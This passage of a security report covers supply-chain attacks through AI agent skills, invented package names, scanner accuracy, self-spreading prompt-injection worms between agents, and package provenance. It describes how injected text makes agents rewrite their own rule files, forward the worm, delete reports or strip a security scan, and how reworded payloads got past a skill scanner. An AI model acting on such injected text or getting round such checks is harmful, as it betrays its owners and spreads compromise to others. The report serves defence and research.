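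3. The developer discovers the infection and removes the package.
4. The next time the developer opens the project, the coding tool carries out the hook or task and starts the malware again.

This account comes from *Massive Supply Chain Worm Targets npm and PyPI*, a second-hand summary that credits VentureBeat. The summary adds that the worm installed a background program that survived a restart. First-hand reports on other worms make the account credible. Unit 42 analyzed ChainDrop, the worm of August 2026, and found that it too persisted through developer and AI coding tools. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* quotes a worm author's documentation, which lists Claude's settings hooks among the ways to spread.

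A hook can spread because developers often keep a project's settings in the same shared repository as its code. On 30 April 2026 Upwind, a cloud security company, found a malicious version of the official package for Intercom, a customer service platform. The package put files disguised as Claude configuration into every branch, or parallel version, of the repositories it reached. Upwind advised people to replace their credentials even if they had only opened an affected repository. A lock file or a cooldown does not protect a colleague who opens the repository, because the malware arrives with the company's own source code.

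A malicious skill can also affect later sessions. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill called project-init that needed to run only once. After that, every new session of the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

### Packages that a model invented

Coding assistants can also lead developers to malware without being infected themselves. They sometimes suggest a package that doesn't exist, usually one with a plausible name. Installing it fails unless an attacker has noticed the invented name and registered it, in which case the developer gets the attacker's package. If an agent chooses and installs packages by itself, there may be nobody to question an unfamiliar name.

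Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names when writing code. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

An attacker can't register every name a model might invent, so the attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to invented names and ran each of them ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, note the names that recur, and register those. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, reported in 2024 that he had registered one invented name, huggingface-cli, with an empty package.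 It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months.

The commercial models in the 2025 study belonged to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. Current models probably invent fewer package names, but they also choose far more packages. If a company's agents choose 10,000 packages a month and invent one name in 1,000, they will request ten packages that don't exist that month.

An agent can check that a package name exists in the registry before installing it, but this check stops working once an attacker has registered the name. It is safer to refuse packages that are new or have few users, or to allow only packages from an approved list. These rules also help against packages whose names are one typo away from a real one. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes an npm worm from February 2026 that used such names, including imitations of Claude Code's package name, and tampered with the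 AI tools on victims' machines.

### How well the defences work

Marketplaces can review skills before listing them, but reviews miss many malicious ones. *MalSkills* reports finding 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub. AIR found one of the fake coding skills still listed in the free directory skills.sh, where it had passed three independent audits. In June, the same company had shown that it could get a harmless fake skill past well-known scanners, and it says the skill reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

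ClawHub's three scanners rarely agree. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, and 468 by all three. VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally classed as malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them, although it flagged 49% of all skills. SkillSpector looks for skills that request too much authority or don't disclose what they do, which is a different problem from malware. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206, so the verdict was based on other information, such as who had published the skill. A language model gave the verdicts and most were not checked by hand, so these figures measure agreement more than accuracy.

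ClawHub's review also classed 25,504 skills (38%) as suspicious. Blocking them all would remove many useful tools. One of the suspicious skills was a remote control for Roku televisions from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It could also take commands over the messaging app Telegram without making this clear.

Companies that run a scanner themselves have the same problem. The small firm Workloft used SkillSpector, without its optional language model, to scan 107 skills, plugins and configurations. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, report 276 serious warnings, none of which involved anything malicious. Seven pointed to real weaknesses and 269 were false alarms, some caused by security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block. The scanner also stopped nine of ten malicious skills that Workloft had planted, so it was useful as long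 as somebody had time to read the warnings.

Permission prompts, where the agent asks the user before running a command, cover only part of the risk. The attackers behind ClawHavoc asked people to install the malware themselves. MemTensor's plugin started its malware from its own code, which would not have triggered a prompt that covers only the model's actions. When a prompt does appear, the user has usually just chosen the skill and wants it to work. Koc and colleagues cite studies of ordinary programming tools in which developers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings, and there is little reason to expect more patience with an agent that asks many times a day.

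An allow-list, which permits only add-ons the company has approved, takes most of these decisions away from individual users. The list also has to specify a fixed version of each add-on. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned skills and only later added code to steal credentials. A company that had approved such a skill by name alone would have received the malicious update automatically. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though download counts overstate the number of victims, as they do for packages.

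Many developers don't pin versions even for ordinary packages, including nearly half of LiteLLM's users at the time of the March attack. Pinning a skill's version also achieves little if the skill makes the agent fetch further instructions from a website or relies on a tool server that someone else can change. The insurer would have to keep its own reviewed copy of each skill and reject any that loads code or instructions from elsewhere.

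A large insurer can afford that work, but a firm of ten people probably can't, and it may not be able to buy the protection either. Anthropic began scanning Claude add-ons for malicious code in August 2026, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) points out that teams as small as two can use the same marketplace and Anthropic tells them to read the code themselves.

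## Can a worm spread between AI agents through text alone?

A malicious skill does nothing until someone installs it, but the insurer's claims agent reads e-mails from strangers all day. If one of those e-mails gets the agent to repeat its text in the next message it sends, and the recipient also uses an agent, the text can spread without anyone installing anything. Researchers have built worms that work this way since 2024. They spread well on test networks, but as of late September 2026 there was no confirmed case outside a test.

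These worms attack the model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind, which uses its own model to break into one machine after another.

### Why models follow instructions they find in data

A language model reads a single stream of tokens, called its context. An agent's context includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched. The software puts markers between these parts, and developers train models to give the operator priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learned this priority from examples. Training can therefore make a model more likely to ignore a command hidden in an e-mail, but can't guarantee that it will.

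Developers can't train a model to ignore every instruction in fetched text, because many useful tasks require following them. An engineer wants a coding agent to follow the installation guide it opens, and a customer who asks an insurer to pay into a new account may have a good reason. Whether the agent should comply depends on who wrote the text and what that person has the right to request, and the agent often has to guess both from the text itself. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* therefore describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, like phishing.

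*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of an agent infected by a worm. Another agent in a group chat welcomed it and told it to add some setup steps to its own rules. The agent concluded that this was part of joining the group and added them. The attack did not have to override the model's safety training, because the agent thought it was doing its job.

### How text survives a restart

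An injected instruction normally disappears when the session ends. But agents that run for weeks keep notes for themselves, and these notes can preserve the instruction. OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose users get skills from ClawHub, stores its personality in one text file and its operating rules in another. It can edit both files, and it loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. A worm can use this in five steps.

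1. The text reaches an agent in a message, document or web page.
2. The agent copies it into one of its own files.
3. A later session loads the file, and the text now looks like the agent's own rules.
4. The agent follows it, which includes sending the text to other agents.
5. One of those agents copies it into its own files, and the cycle resumes at step 3.

How well a message spreads depends on which file the agent saves it in. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed self-spreading messages along chains of simulated agents whose memory was wiped between meetings. Agents that had saved the message in their personality file, which loads automatically, infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it in another file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they overlooked the file after the wipe and never mentioned it.

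Some text can spread without touching the agent's files. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had generated self-copying injections during simulated tasks in June. In one of them, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a user asked an agent to reply to an e-mail from a personal trainer's assistant. Hidden text in the e-mail made the agent answer in Spanish and quote the entire message, so the reply carried the hidden text to its recipient. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes more damaging examples, in which a fake system warning led one agent to delete a folder of reports and a fake note led another to remove a security scan from a build script. These examples show one agent reproducing the text, but OpenAI did not publish a chain in which a second agent copied the text from the first.

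### Morris II, 2024

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built the first well-known worm of this kind in 2024 and named it after the Morris worm. The worm targeted an e-mail assistant that stores incoming messages and, when writing a new one, looks up old messages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. It was a single e-mail with three parts: text to make the model give it priority, an instruction to repeat the whole text in the output, and a harmful task such as adding private details from the victim's mail.

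The mailbox took the place of the agent's files. The assistant stored the poisoned message there automatically, and any later search could retrieve it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the updated study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose e-mails became a standard research collection. In one setup, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the worm grows only if each infected assistant writes more than five messages to uninfected ones. If everybody uses the same vulnerable assistant, an office worker can send that many in a morning.

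The researchers also passed the worm through 20 assistants in a row. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text still copied itself and carried out its task nearly every time. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, success fell to 64%, which still means losing only about 2% of copies at each hop. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers built the simplified assistants themselves, so the experiment showed that such a worm could exist but not that real mailboxes were at risk.

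### AgentWorm's 2,250 trials

Zhang and colleagues attacked software that people use. They ran several copies of OpenClaw, unmodified and with its default settings, on a private network and infected one of them by hand. It then had up to three attempts, each of up to eight turns of conversation, to infect another. They tried three routes:

- a link to a web page containing the instructions
- a recommendation to install a malicious skill
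- a direct message containing the full text

The experiment combined each of the three routes with three payloads. One payload collected information about the machine, one wasted computing power, and one fetched further instructions from a website. Each combination ran 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim agent wrote the text into its operating rules, carried out the payload after a restart, and passed the text on when someone sent it a routine message.

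The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, with rates of 82% through skills, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. A malicious skill is an ordinary supply-chain attack, though an unusually persuasive one. The direct-message rate is the most relevant to whether text alone is enough, because only direct messages had to pass through the agents' own writing.

The choice of model made a large difference. The attack succeeded against MiniMax-M2.5 in 84% of trials and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 78%, compared with 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after three, which leads Zhang and colleagues to conclude that repeated requests weaken a model's resistance. But if the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 90%. GLM-5's rate rose from 48% to only 56%, when independent attempts would have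 brought it to 86%. A model that refuses once will therefore usually refuse again, so anyone who can choose the model benefits from picking a more resistant one.

None of the five came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but Papadopoulos and colleagues tested models from those companies, using messages that a program had refined over many rounds to spread better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass any of them on, even when the message was already in its personality file, and warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so a company can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

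Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 infected agents five times each, and none removed the worm's text from its rules. Some agents also spread the worm without carrying out its payload, so an administrator looking for damage would miss them. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the text into its rules in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the payload in only 48%, because it often refused to run the suspicious command.

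AgentWorm also works on Hermes Agent, an independent framework that scans skills as it installs them. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but after Zhang and colleagues reworded them, they passed the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. The scanner checked for suspicious commands, but the part of the payload that makes the worm spread is written in ordinary English.

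### When the chain fades and when it grows

To measure how far the worm travels, Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains in which each newly infected agent met one uninfected agent, for up to five hops. The second column of the table gives the share of hops that succeeded. The other columns are calculated from that share, assuming it stays the same at every hop.

| Route | Success per hop | Chain survives 5 hops | Chain survives 10 hops | New infections at hop 5 if every agent meets two others |
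|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | 96% | 82% | 66% | 26 |
| Web page | 86% | 47% | 22% | 15 |
| Direct message | 74% | 22% | 5% | 7 |

A worm that passes along a single-file chain of agents always dies out, because each hop can lose infections but never add them. If each agent meets several others, the worm can grow despite these losses. As with package worms, the reproduction number has to exceed 1, so a direct-message worm grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/0.74, or about 1.4, uninfected ones. The table probably overstates how easily the worm spreads. Zhang and colleagues don't say which model they used for the chains, but their default was MiniMax, the most compliant of the five. On Kimi, where 31% of the direct-message trials succeeded, each infected agent would have to meet more than three uninfected ones for the worm to grow.

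The direct-message worm also weakens as it travels. Web pages and skills deliver the same text every time, but an agent that writes the message itself tends to paraphrase it. After a few hops, an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a colleague. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw the same drift in messages that promoted an ideology. One that began by praising America's technological dominance became a note about the kind of processor the agents were running on. Agents kept passing the note along, but the attacker had lost control of what it said. The messages that kept their meaning were the ones that told each agent to copy them word for word.

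Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tried to overcome this weakness with a program that searches for wordings that still work after another model summarises them. They report that it helped but publish no numbers while the makers of the affected software work on fixes. Paraphrasing is a side effect of how agents write, so it would be unwise to rely on it as a defence.

Zhang and colleagues also project how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations in April 2026. Even with Kimi, about 95% would be infected in the long run if owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents in each round of contacts. If owners cleaned half of them every round, between 37% and 58% would still be infected, depending on the language model. These results depend heavily on the assumption that every agent contacts five others per round, a rate nobody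 has measured. If each agent contacted only one other per round and owners cleaned half the infected agents, the worm would die out in the same projection.

A worm may not need many hops to spread widely if many agents read the same source. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading systems run by language models. Fourteen read the news, so one poisoned article could reach many of them at once. Ten pass free text between their own agents.

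### The sandbox that nobody switched on

OpenClaw already had a sandbox setting that stopped AgentWorm. When an owner turns it on, every tool runs in a temporary container, and the system deletes the container's files at the end of the session. An infected agent can still edit its rules, but the system deletes those edits with the other files. In tests on four models, the attack never succeeded with the sandbox on. The design supports this result more than the number of trials does, because the system deletes the files however the attacker words the message.

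Restricting the commands an agent may run, the more obvious precaution, did much less to stop the worm from spreading. It blocked all three payloads, which reduced the official success rate to zero. But agents still wrote the worm into their rules in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files and sends messages through separate functions that the restriction doesn't cover. The owner would see no damage until someone relaxed the restriction or wrote a payload that needed no commands.

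To find out how many owners use these settings, Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Of the 50 files that came from real use (36 backups and 14 active deployments), none had the sandbox or the command restriction turned on. Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login, but a login only controls who can talk to the agent, and a worm arrives in messages from those who already can. The 50 files are not a fair sample of 40,000 installations because they come only from people who publish their settings, but they still make widespread use of the sandbox unlikely. If even 10% of owners had turned it on, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including none of them.

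One reason owners turn down security settings is that they are a nuisance. An owner who had to approve commands by hand reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day and turned the feature down. The sandbox also discards useful changes that the agent makes to its files. Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to ship with the sandbox on, so that owners have to choose to turn it off.

A sandbox of this type protects the agent's files but not its outgoing messages. Zha and Wang tested file writing and messaging separately on one framework. When they turned off file writing, the text could still spread but no longer survived a restart, and when they turned off messaging, it survived but couldn't spread. A worm like Morris II, which is stored in mailboxes and spreads through replies, might therefore get past a sandbox that stops AgentWorm.

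### Write, read, act

To find what such worms have in common, Zha and Wang wrote a program that reads an agent framework's source code and traces which stored text can end up in the model's context. In three unnamed open-source frameworks, it found 31 files or memories that an agent can write to and will later read back. Of these, 26 enter the context as part of the user's request and five as part of the system prompt. Models followed planted text more often when it appeared in the user's request. Zha and Wang suggest that models learn to treat a user's words as instructions and attend most to the text that comes last. They report the two rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

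The most dangerous of the 31 were lists of pending tasks that the agent checks on a timer, even when nobody is using it. Starting from one message, a worm in such a list spread over three hops within each framework without human involvement, and over three hops between different frameworks that shared a messaging channel. An infected agent that could only edit files and send messages also got a more powerful agent to run commands for it. The tests used only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and now old. Both followed the worm's instructions every time.

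All these attacks follow one pattern:

W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), where t₁ < t₂ < t₃

First, the agent saves text influenced by an outsider to a file (the tainted write). Later, the file's contents enter the model's context (the exposed read). The agent then takes a high-risk action, such as sending a message, running a command or changing its own rules. The agent is allowed to take each of these steps, and weeks may pass between them, so a filter that examines one step at a time won't flag any of them. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous for an agent than writing, because a poisoned file does no harm until it reaches the part of the system that makes decisions.

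### How to break the pattern

Zha and Wang's defence interrupts the pattern at the point where doing so has the smallest downside. The software around the model enforces the defence, so the model doesn't have to recognise an attack.

- Files that define the agent's identity and rules are sealed. Only an administrator can change them.
- If outside text has influenced an ordinary file, the software marks it as tainted and won't load it into the model's context while the agent can take high-risk actions. Other programs may still check or convert the file.
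- The agent can write anything into a store of proposed memories, but the software moves an entry into permanent memory only if it fits a fixed format. A date or a preference may pass. An instruction does not.
- When the agent reads something from outside, such as an e-mail, the software marks the session as contaminated. The agent may go on to summarise or classify, but high-risk actions are blocked or need approval.

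The proof that no worm can complete the pattern under these rules has two cases. If the text comes back through a file, it was written there earlier, so the file is marked and the software refuses to load it. If the text comes straight from outside, there was no earlier write, but the session is now contaminated and can't take the action. Anything a contaminated session writes is also marked, so passing the text through a second or third file doesn't get around the rules.

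The proof assumes that the software controls every read and every high-risk action, that the marks survive restarts and renamed files, that the system starts out clean, and that only something other than the model may remove a mark. Given these assumptions, the theorem follows almost directly from the rules. It shows that the rules leave no gap between them, but not that any real system enforces them. An agent with free use of a command line could copy a tainted file without the software detecting it. Cohen's limit on virus detection doesn't apply to this defence, because the defence doesn't depend on deciding whether a text is malicious.

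The defence makes agents less convenient to use. Zha and Wang report that it blocked all their attacks on one framework without disrupting legitimate work, but they don't publish measurements of the delay it caused or the number of harmless actions it stopped. The inconvenience could be serious for the insurer, because the claims agent's whole job is to read e-mails from outside and then pay money or write back, and the rules treat both as high-risk actions after an exposed read. If the rules were applied literally, a human would have to approve every claim.

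One way around this is to clean the information instead of approving the action. A model that can't take actions could read the e-mail and fill in a form with a policy number, a date and an amount. An ordinary program would check the form and pass it to the agent that pays. That agent would never see the customer's sentences, and a worm can't fit into a date field. This works for routine claims but not for a customer whose problem doesn't fit the form, and it doesn't stop a customer from lying about the amount.

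### Other ways to separate instructions from data

Most developers have first tried to make the model resist attacks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks and credits this with a sixfold reduction in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. It has since added self-copying text to the attacks used in training. The company still accepts that prompt injection may never disappear completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

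A partial defence helps more against a worm than against a thief targeting one victim. If training cut the 74% success rate per hop to a sixth, or about 12%, an infected agent would have to contact more than eight others for the worm to grow. But a thief who can send the insurer's agent a hundred different e-mails would still expect several to work.

Owners can also add a warning to the agent's instructions at no cost, but the evidence on whether it helps is contradictory. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one paragraph about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even against messages refined to get past it, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the worm. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules that OpenClaw users recommend to one another. General advice to be careful cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule against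 treating outside content as instructions brought it to 53%. Even the strictest set, which forbade changes to the agent's own files at outsiders' request, left it at 37%.

The two groups used different models, and AgentWorm could also arrive through a skill or a web page, but it succeeded in 35% of direct-message trials even under the strictest rules. After infection, the worm's instructions sit in the same file as the rule against them, which may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues saw models follow whichever was more specific, usually the worm's instructions. A warning is worth adding, but the insurer would have to test it on the model it uses.

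A stronger version of this idea puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Zha and Wang acknowledge that this reduces confusion, but it doesn't help once an agent has copied the text into its own rules, because the text arrives through the trusted channel. Zhang and colleagues propose a protected zone in the context for the system prompt, with a filter for everything else. They did not build it, and it would have the same weakness unless the agent's files were also protected.

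Google has added a second model that checks an agent's plans against what the user asked for. According to Gizmodo, this model never receives content from third parties, so a poisoned e-mail can't reach it directly. It should catch an agent that e-mails strangers when the user asked for a summary. It would be less likely to catch the reply to the personal trainer, because the user did ask for an e-mail and many people quote the original message in their replies.

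The remaining designs assume that the agent will sometimes be fooled. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds and will meet people who lie to get them, so the company has to limit what any one worker can give away. The insurer could cap the amount its agent pays without approval and let it write only to the customer whose claim is open. The second limit directly hinders a worm because each infected agent can reach fewer others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends a similar cap on how many agents can receive one message. Together, these limits may keep the reproduction number below 1, even though they don't make the model harder to deceive.

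### Outside the laboratory

AgentWorm's agents all ran on one computer and talked through a simulated channel with little other activity. Zhang and colleagues expect real groups to be harder to infect, because other messages would distract the agents, people might notice a strange request, and some platforms cut long messages short. They also kept the worm's wording fixed, so the tests don't show how much better a determined attacker could do.

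Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the effect of distraction. They built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to evolve messages that would spread through its posts. Their method had worked well when agents met in pairs, but it failed on the network. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and when an infected agent did repost the text, it was mixed with so much other content that it infected no one. The only version that spread moderately well also got agents to run a script that overwrote their personality files, so it was part text and part ordinary malware. Agents with work to do spread the message poorly even in pairs, because they focused on their tasks and did not pass it on.

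They then searched the real Moltbook and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no sign that any had been very successful. As of September 2026, OpenAI also had no indication that self-copying injections had played a part in a real incident. But agents do most of their work in e-mails and company chats, which are harder to search than public posts. A worm that only quoted itself at the bottom of replies could spread widely before anyone thought to look for it.

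## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Zha and Wang's defence against text worms tracks where text came from, without having to judge whether it is malicious. Developers can similarly check where a software package came from. npm introduced signed provenance records in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Attackers have since published malware with valid provenance records.

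### From a hash to a provenance record

Suppose the insurer's engineers install version 2.4 of claimsort, an imaginary npm package that sorts claims by type.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make a second file that matches a hash computed with modern methods. The insurer's lock file records the hash of claimsort 2.4, so an engineer who installs it next month gets either the same bytes or an error. The hash doesn't show who made the file. If version 2.4 was already malicious when the lock file recorded its hash, the malware will pass the check every time someone installs it.

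To create a digital signature, software computes a file's hash and signs it with a key, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. Anyone can then check that the key's holder signed this exact file. But a thief who steals claimsort's key can use it to sign malware. For this reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry coalition CoSAI, points to short-lived certificates like those of Sigstore, a signing service. Sigstore checks the signer's login, issues the certificate, and enters the signature in a public log.

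A provenance record adds information about how the package was built. When claimsort's build pipeline runs on GitHub, it can produce a signed record of the source repository, the exact version of the source code and the automated job that built the package. An attacker who steals the maintainer's npm password and uploads a fake version 2.5 from a laptop can't produce such a record for the real repository.

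SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades these records. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels.

| Build level | Requirement | What it takes to forge claimsort's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record to forge |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
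| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secret away from the build steps | A flaw in the service that most attackers couldn't exploit |

No level shows that claimsort is safe, because a criminal who writes a program that steals passwords and builds it on a Level 3 service also gets a flawless provenance record.

### Thompson's compiler

An engineer can follow a provenance record back to the source code and read it. Ken Thompson's rigged compiler, which Bishop described, shows why reading the source code isn't enough. Thompson (1984) built up the trick in three stages in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

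1. He showed a program that reproduces its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.
2. He pointed out that a compiler can know things its source code no longer states. To teach the C compiler a new symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's numerical code, 11, into the source once and compiles it. After that, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the working compiler already knows the number.
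3. He combined the two ideas. The additions that planted his secret login password also reproduced themselves whenever the compiler compiled its own source code. After compiling them once, he could delete them from the source, and every later compiler still contained them.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His trick would work in any program that handles other programs, and it is harder to detect in lower-level ones. The provenance record for claimsort can therefore correctly list clean source code even if an infected tool in the pipeline produced an infected package.

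David A. Wheeler later described a way to check a compiler for this kind of tampering. The tester compiles the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with and compiling always gives the same output, the final result matches the original compiler byte for byte. The method fails if both compilers have been tampered with in the same way.

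### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack's developers published malware from a pipeline they controlled and source code they had reviewed. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* follows the project's own report. On 10 May an outsider proposed a harmless-looking change to one of TanStack's repositories. An automated check ran the outsider's code with the project's permissions, and the code left altered files in a cache that several jobs share.

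The next day, maintainers merged unrelated changes, and the release job loaded the altered files. The malware in them took the short-lived token that identifies the job to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, it published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages, according to GitLab's advisory. Replacing long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, which PyPI recommends as a defense against package worms, would not have helped, because the attackers never stole a long-lived token.

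All 84 versions had valid provenance records, which correctly named TanStack's repository and its release job. Outside researchers noticed the malware within about 20 minutes, but TanStack's monitoring did not detect it. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests.

### What the SLSA project replied

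Several reports stated that the infected packages had valid SLSA Level 3 records. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Under Level 3, one build must not be able to alter another's cache, and build steps must not be able to reach the signing identity. The attackers relied on doing both, so a service that met these requirements would have stopped the attack.

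The reply also concedes that no build level can show that the code that ran was the code its developers intended, or that a project doesn't give strangers' code too many permissions. It acknowledges that a rule accepting only packages from the expected repository and job would have let all 84 versions through. Developers on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build script, so they also have to trust whoever controls that script.

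SLSA recommends combining its build records with other controls. Projects can also publish signed evidence that somebody reviewed each source change, and they can monitor their pipelines. Both TanStack jobs that published malware ended with the status "failure", so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have revealed the attack within minutes.

Critics think the records give people false confidence. *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026), a blog post by the security company Runtime Verification, objects to the assumption that a package from the real publisher "does what it claims". The reports that mistook Level 2 for Level 3 support the criticism, since even people who write about security misread the records. But the TanStack records contained nothing false, and the mistake was to treat a statement of origin as proof that the package was safe.

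### Valid records for dishonest code

Level 3 would not have stopped some of the later attacks. On 1 June an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published infected versions of 32 of the software company's packages. According to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026), the attacker used the account to add a new release job to three repositories without review. The job produced valid records, and a better-isolated build service would have run the same job.

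In August, Socket reported malicious versions of the code generator OpenAPI React Query Codegen that also had valid provenance records. So did a malicious release of dforge-mcp, a tool server for agents, on 9 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that someone used the dforge-mcp maintainer's account for 105 minutes and changed three lines so that any change to the main code started a release. The malicious version was the latest for about 36 minutes. CloudSEK, which investigated, commented: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The record did help the investigators, because the public log still identifies the attacker's change to the code.

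Requiring a second person to approve every change would have made the Red Hat and dforge-mcp attacks harder. Attackers can still get around this requirement. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

A trusted-publishing setting can name a repository that the package's owner no longer controls. npm lets the owner designate a GitHub repository as the package's publisher, but if a project abandons a repository name, someone else may be able to claim it. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that GitHub now cancels a package's link to a repository if nobody validates it within 48 hours.

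### How many attacks the records could catch

Most attackers still don't go through the victim's pipeline. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined npm's malware warnings from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 established packages. Only 119 of those versions, from 46 packages, came through the project's own trusted publisher. The count of 46 is probably too low, because TanStack and Red Hat alone account for 74 packages. Most of the other versions probably came from stolen accounts or tokens and had no provenance.

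A missing provenance record should be a useful warning only if the package's earlier versions had one. This was true of 289 of the 1,654 packages (17.5%). LiteLLM had published no provenance records before the attack of March 2026, so users could not have identified the malicious versions by their lack of one.

pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installation tool, has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, with 41 malicious releases in total. The rule would have refused 17 of them. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence, mostly a provenance record from a repository of their own, because the rule checks only what kind of evidence exists.

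A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. A cooldown is therefore more useful to the insurer than pnpm's rule, though the rule flagged all five releases that a one-day cooldown might have let through. The rule also blocks legitimate software. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023.

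Few packages have provenance records. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found them for the latest versions of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found much higher rates on npm, 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but counted only packages that regularly release new versions. Engineers are more likely to install packages like these, so the lower figures overstate how often the packages they install lack provenance records.

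### Building the package again

Unlike a provenance record, an independent rebuild can reveal malware added during the build. Another organisation builds claimsort from its source code on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would have differed from the infected ones. A rebuild would not have exposed the Tensorlake malware, which was in the public source code and so would have been in the rebuilt package too.

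The comparison works only if building the same source twice gives the same bytes. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has achieved this for over 96% of its packages, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). Debian builds packages on its own machines and records the tools it used. npm and PyPI leave building to each maintainer, so an outsider has to work out how the maintainer built the package.

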